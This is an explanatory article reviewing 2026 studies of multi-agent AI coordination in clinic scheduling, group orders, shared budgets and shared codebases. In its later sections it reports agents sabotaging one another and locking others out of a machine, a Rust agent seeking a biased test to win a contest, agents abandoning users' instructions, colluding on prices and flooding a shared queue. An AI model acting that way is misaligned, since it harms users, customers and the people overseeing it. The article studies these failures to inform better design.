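A fixed order can also help agents that try to take the same resources at the same time. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found that telling agents to take resources in a set order eliminated coordination failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often. Instructions that made the agents behave differently from one another worked equally well.

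### Urgent patients and shared notes

In the clinic, each caller has a separate agent, and all agents see the same calendar and patient records. Urgent patients call during the morning, when every appointment is already taken. An agent has to give the urgent patient a routine patient's appointment and find the routine patient a new time, which the clinic's written procedure allows.

One patient, Dennis, takes the blood thinner warfarin. A dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the *assembled* version of the scenario, he explains this in one call. In the *scattered* version, he asks only to postpone next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic in passing when she calls another agent about her inhaler 76 minutes later.

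| Model | Scattered: coordinator / messaging team | Assembled: coordinator / messaging team |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% / 70.2% | 83.3% / 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% / 44.8% | 88.7% / 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% / 56.9% | 96.8% / 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% / 44.9% | 89.9% / 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76.3% / 67.9% | 92.1% / 82.5% |

Scattered information explains much of the gap for Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models. Their teams nearly matched their coordinators when each patient explained everything in one call. The gap for Opus 5 was about as large in both versions, so scattered information does not explain it.

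With four of the five models, silent teams did at least as well as messaging teams. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them, and Qwen teams in 80.9% and 76.5%. Silent teams could still share information by adding notes to a patient's record. The agent who speaks to Dennis's daughter can record the antibiotic there, and any agent who opens his record will see it. To send a message, that agent has to know which of up to 51 colleagues needs the information. In the computing budget, silent teams could see everyone's jobs and spending, but not why the jobs mattered.

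Silent teams could do well because they shared notes, but that doesn't explain why messages made some teams worse. Messages may have interrupted the work, because sending one ended an agent's turn even if the caller still had no appointment. GPT-5.6 Terra was the exception to the pattern, scoring 63.4% without messages and 66.6% with them. Without messages, some of its agents stopped responding altogether, which left about 6% of urgent patients in the scattered scenarios with unanswered calls and could account for most of the difference.

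For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed in the scattered scenarios, some agent eventually had all the relevant facts. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, gave self-care advice or suggested the emergency department.

The most effective remedy addressed this directly with three instructions:

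- Do not substitute advice, a waiting list or a later date for a same-day appointment.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the appointment before ending the call.

With these instructions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators, which did not have the instructions, reached 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively. Two other sets of instructions raised Opus 5's result almost as much. All three sets included the first rule, so it was probably the most important one for Opus 5, although the researchers did not test it alone. For Sonnet 5, the instruction to act on information from other callers also mattered. The team reached only 82.9% when another instruction replaced it.

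### Group orders and unread messages

In the group orders, the agents usually sent the necessary information, but it often arrived too late. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked the group not to buy him the expensive certified gluten-free meal, so that the others can eat properly. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him, and an order that respects his wishes costs $91.90.

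Across all 25 scenarios, Opus 5 honoured the special request 88% of the time as a coordinator and 44% as a messaging team. The rates for Sonnet 5 were 75% and 37%. Coordinators also did better than messaging teams in the nine scenarios where the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication. Silent teams rarely honoured the request.

The timing of messages explains much of this. An agent receives messages only between turns, but it can fill the basket and pay within a single turn. Across four models, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99% of completed orders, but it arrived before payment in only 47 to 67%. Teams honoured the request in 56 to 68% of orders when it arrived in time and in 19 to 36% when it did not.

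Agents also undid each other's work. At least one agent changed the order against the special request in 65 to 77% of runs, for example by adding food the user had declined. Agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. Paliskara and colleagues do not claim that either behaviour caused the poor results.

To test remedies, they repeated runs in which a Claude team had failed. They also repeated the runs without changes, because a failed run can succeed the second time by chance. The table shows how often the team honoured the request in these repeated runs.

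| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on the order and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Appointing a lead made almost no difference in the group orders, where the problem was an agent deciding too soon. A lead can also pay before reading its messages, so the software had to make the agent wait. Appointing someone to decide did help with the computing budget, because nobody had been making a decision.

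Written rules were also less effective than in the clinic. The researchers gave new teams house rules for the orders, including one against changing another user's items without permission from that user's agent. The teams honoured the request more often, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5, but more than 90% of harmful changes to other users' items came before the affected user's agent had sent any message. A rule that requires agents to consult one another is harder to follow when messages arrive late, whereas an agent in the clinic could book an appointment without waiting for anyone.

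### How secure is the comparison?

Software calculated the main scores from records of completed jobs, bookings and orders, without relying on an AI judge. Claude models decided whether a takeover had the owner's consent and whether a claim about a person was unsupported, and nobody checked these labels against human judgments. The figures based on these labels are therefore less certain than the gaps between teams and coordinators.

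The researchers had to assign a value to each job and code change, but they got much the same results with 1,000 other sets of values that kept the same order of priority. With the original values, the Opus 5 coordinator beat the messaging team in all 22 computing-budget scenarios with usable data. With each of the other four models, the team won in three to seven of 25 scenarios, so a coordinator is usually, but not always, better.

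The choice of scenarios may have favoured coordinators. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios to ensure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. This helps separate problems of coordination from medical or technical ones, but it also excludes cases that are hard for a coordinator and might have been easier for a team.

The users were scripts or language models, and mostly left their agents to work alone. Real users might notice a problem and call each other. Each run also covered only one night, morning or order, while real users might share the same budget every night, which would let them reward restraint and cooperate only if others did.

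### One agent serving several users

The coordinators' task was also easier than it might be in practice, because in every setting except the clinic they received all the users' requests together and clearly labelled. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead had one agent plan a trip for a group of simulated users who mostly revealed their preferences only when asked. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified 64% of the preferences, and no other model identified more than 31%.

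The plans were usually unworkable. At most 12% passed all the checks on transport, hotels, schedules and costs. Even with the fairest model, the least satisfied traveller's score averaged 54% of the most satisfied traveller's. The study shows that using a single agent does not guarantee a feasible or fair result. It did not test separate agents, which might have done no better.

Serving several people also makes simple tasks harder. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, asked single agents to arrange meetings between simulated users. The best of 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. In a further test with four older models, the calendars stayed the same but one organiser answered for all the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so keeping track of several people caused much of the difficulty.

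These scores depend on which model simulates the users. When Yang and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, three agents' success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Results from other experiments with simulated users, including some in *Worse Together*, could also depend on the model used.

An agent's task is simpler if it consults many people but serves only one. In *LLM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme studied agents that question colleagues on behalf of one user in simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people. Such an agent has to find out who knows what, but does not have to decide whose request takes priority.

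### When users do not trust a coordinator

A coordinator needs access to everyone's requests, which users may not want to share. Yang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could keep protected information from unauthorised users who tried to trick it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. People who work for competing companies or disagree about priorities may also object to an agent that another user controls.

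Agents may rely on a coordinator even when they can contact each other directly. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. The assistants' agents could write to each other but never did, so the professor's agent negotiated with each one. In one set-up, the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4. With seven assistants, the professor's agent never succeeded when it handled each conversation separately, but succeeded 90% of the time when it could see all the replies together.

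A group chat greatly reduced the number of messages, but agents still replied to proposals that others had already changed. GPT-5.4 agents also believed another agent every time it falsely told them that an existing appointment had been cancelled. Forcing agents to read their messages, as the software did for the group orders, would not prevent this.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coordination depends on sharing private information. Groups of five agents, running on different models, scheduled meetings without access to each other's calendars. When some appointments were harder to move than others, the models successfully scheduled 77 to 84% of their meetings. Agents that sent more messages did not consistently cause less disruption. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its users' calendars, but it rarely mentioned how hard an appointment would be to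 move, and the burden of moving appointments was shared least evenly for this model.

Zou and colleagues also tested fixed procedures that do not use language models. In one, each participant tells whoever called the meeting how inconvenient every possible time would be, and the caller chooses the least inconvenient. This scheduled every meeting without a permanent coordinator. Two others, in which participants revealed almost nothing, scheduled only 46 to 63% of meetings. But the successful procedure requires honest reports, because a user who exaggerated the inconvenience of moving their own appointments could get the others to move theirs.

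## Coding agents with separate or conflicting instructions

Agents that share a calendar compete for times, so getting one user a better time often inconveniences another. Agents that edit the same computer program can often satisfy every user, but only if their changes work together. When users want things that no single program can provide, even perfect teamwork leaves at least one of them disappointed.

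### Two features in one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the program, but could message the other at any time. Software then merged the two copies, resolved trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and ran the tests for both features.

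The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so every pair of agents had a solvable task. In 77% of tasks, however, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted. For comparison, a single agent also tried to build both features.

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
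| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report an average drop in success of 30%, but their counts imply a drop of 46%. Across the five models, single agents solved 1,040 tasks and pairs solved 559. In a small test of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

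Dividing the work does not have to cause such losses. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same conditions, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time.

### Messages, promises and expectations

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs that sent no messages succeeded about as often. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 52% otherwise. But agents that agree on where to make changes may still have different ideas of what the code should do.

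*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. A shop's program looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds this up by keeping a copy of each price, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when a price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict. But when the new function cuts a price from 100 to 80, customers who look it up still see 100, because the function doesn't delete the copy.

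Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong expectation. Its partner had clearly explained what it was doing, but the agent carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment or made one that its partner had no way to check.
- In 26%, communication failed, for example because an agent never answered a question.

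Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

Newer models score higher, but they can still do worse in pairs than alone. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so the original scores are probably too low for both single agents and pairs. On 47 of the remaining tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone, while an ordinary pair of Opus 4.6 agents solved 13. A pair using Relic, a system that enforces working rules through software, solved 28. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that this pair was better than one agent, but the rules seem to have removed most of the loss from working in pairs.

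### Developers who do not know about each other

The CooperBench agents knew that they had a partner. In a large company, two developers may give their agents separate requests without knowing about each other, so each agent is an outsider to the other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 155 pairs of requests in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*.

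Some requests involve changing the same code, although one program can satisfy both. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capitalization, the other wants the option of sorting it in reverse, and both agents rewrite the same line. Other requests involve different pieces of code that have to work together, as when one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that requires that function to return a dictionary.

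The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers, on 50 pairs of the first kind and 35 of the second.

| Arrangement | Requests compete for the same code | Code has to fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with the best message system | 32% | 77% |
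| Two agents with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

Six combinations of other models and coding software showed the same pattern. Lack of skill does not explain it, since a single agent that could check its work against the tests satisfied both developers' competing requests 98% of the time. Two unaware agents that could also check their work did so only 38% of the time.

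The agents that could message each other usually discussed the right code and often agreed on a design. But they left about a third of their messages unread, and read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. Knowing each other's requests helped because the agents then usually decided who would change the disputed code. When they did, 61% of runs succeeded, compared with 29% when they didn't.

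Having agents work one after the other also helped, but it can favour the developer whose agent goes last. When requests competed, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers. The first developer's request then succeeded in 37% of runs, compared with 73% when the work survived. The second developer's success rate hardly changed. Showing agents the history of edits made overwriting more common, because they often mistook the earlier changes for failed attempts at their own task.

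The uncoordinated party can also be a person. *SWE-Touch* found that coding agents' scores fell by up to 16.5 percentage points when a user edited the code during the task.

These experiments deliberately use requests that are likely to clash, so they do not show how often agents break each other's work in practice. Xia and colleagues looked for such failures in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Agents worked on the two changes in each pair separately, and only one of 834 runs failed because the changes were combined. When the researchers changed a piece of Django that the agent's code relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed.

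The real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed most conflicts. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) similarly points out that a dataset of over 456,000 changes proposed by coding agents omits what happened before each proposal, when two agents may have picked the same task. Unreviewed changes could therefore fail much more often than one time in 834.

### Three agents and three languages

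Better coordination could satisfy both developers in all of these tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which that was impossible. Three copies of one Claude model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of them initially knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

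Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. The sabotage became more aggressive as the agents responded to one another, and some locked others out of the machine.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by *force* if one agent shut out the others, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

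For Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

Mythos 5 was less restrained than these figures suggest. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent had already won by force before it agreed to a truce. A more capable agent may be better at working out that the others are following conflicting instructions, but it is also better at shutting them out. Whether it considers that the instructions might conflict depends on its disposition as well as its ability. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

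A truce can also fail the users. In many of the successful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions.

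Those users may have had reasons other than speed for what they wanted. A user might have chosen TypeScript because the company's staff already know it, and would then receive a program the staff cannot maintain. Both kinds of agreement count as truces, so the 98% does not show how often users had a say.

### When every agent makes the same choice

The three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so they were likely to respond to sabotage similarly. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make identical choices even with many options. In an early version of a software project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work within the project) the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

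A shared name is easy to fix, but agents that all behave the same way can overwhelm a system with limited capacity. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

In a simplified version with ten agents, one place becomes free each minute, and the system gives it to a request picked at random.

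| Requests per minute | Agent's chance of the place | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends 1 | 10% | 10 |
| One agent sends 30, the others send 1 | 77% for that agent | 39 |
| Every agent sends 30 | 10% | 300 |

Any one agent benefits from sending more requests, whatever the others do. If all ten do this, no agent's chance improves, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. If that work slows down the jobs, everyone is worse off. People face the same social dilemma, but some would be slow to notice the advantage or reluctant to use it, whereas copies of one model may all discover it at once.

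Deliberate randomness, which helped people in the colouring game, would have prevented most of the clashes over branch names, but it would not have fixed the queue, because every agent would still gain by sending more requests.

Similar agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. In a real market, customers would pay higher prices as a result.

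In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that copies of a model are also likely to go wrong together, because a situation that causes one to go wrong will probably affect the rest. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Agents from several companies would probably behave less alike than the Claude agents in these experiments, though Anthropic still expects them to be more alike than people.

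### Large teams that hardly share code

Agents can avoid conflict by staying out of each other's way. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared store of code, and submitted their changes as *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge changes into the main program.

The researchers measured how many pull requests the team merged and how much code its members shared. An agent's sharing score is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file it wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another scores 0.25.

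| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but both abandoned many of them after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this because each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared work and also merged a high proportion of their pull requests.

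It is unclear whether Sonnet 5's approach produced better software, because all the games were bad. They were hard to understand and ran at speeds that didn't suit people. Keeping to separate files may be sensible if the work divides neatly, but it cannot help when two users need changes to the same line, as in the sorting example.

Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference in the games, although a team lead had helped the personal agents that shared a computing budget.

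### Forums, enforced rules and asking a person

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice. This could help with the job queue, where everyone would benefit from a limit on requests. But the game-building teams already had a forum, and most still clashed or worked separately. An agent also has to read the forum before it acts, which is why the group-order software made agents check their messages before paying.

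Discussion can also spread a shared mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had information the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents in a forum may therefore agree without sharing the fact that should change their decision.

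Rules work better when software enforces them. In Relic, agents propose rules after repeated problems, and the software enforces those the team adopts. One rule required a reviewer to check any change to a shared interface against current test results before merging. Du and colleagues gave such rules to new agents with no memory of the earlier work. The agents passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% when they could read them and 41% when the software also enforced them. The extra gain from enforcement could plausibly be from about 1 to 16 percentage points.

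Enforcement also increased token use. In the main experiment, teams with Relic used 7.3 million tokens per run, compared with 4.3 million for similar teams without it. The Relic agents belonged to one organisation, whereas outsiders have not agreed to any rules. The owner of a shared program could still impose rules on everyone by refusing changes that fail the checks.

No technical rule can decide which of three users should get their preferred language. An agent in that position should stop and ask, but agents are useful for long tasks because they work around obstacles without help. Training could make this conflict worse. Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation may make them hold on to their goals more firmly, while training them to defer to a group may make them too willing to abandon their users' instructions.

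Asking about every overlap would also waste people's time. The two sorting requests need only a better design, which the agents can work out themselves. With the three languages, each agent can tell its own user about the conflict, but somebody with authority over the whole program has to choose. Until that person answers, the agents should leave the program as it is. The owner can make this more likely by withholding permissions that would let one agent lock out the others.
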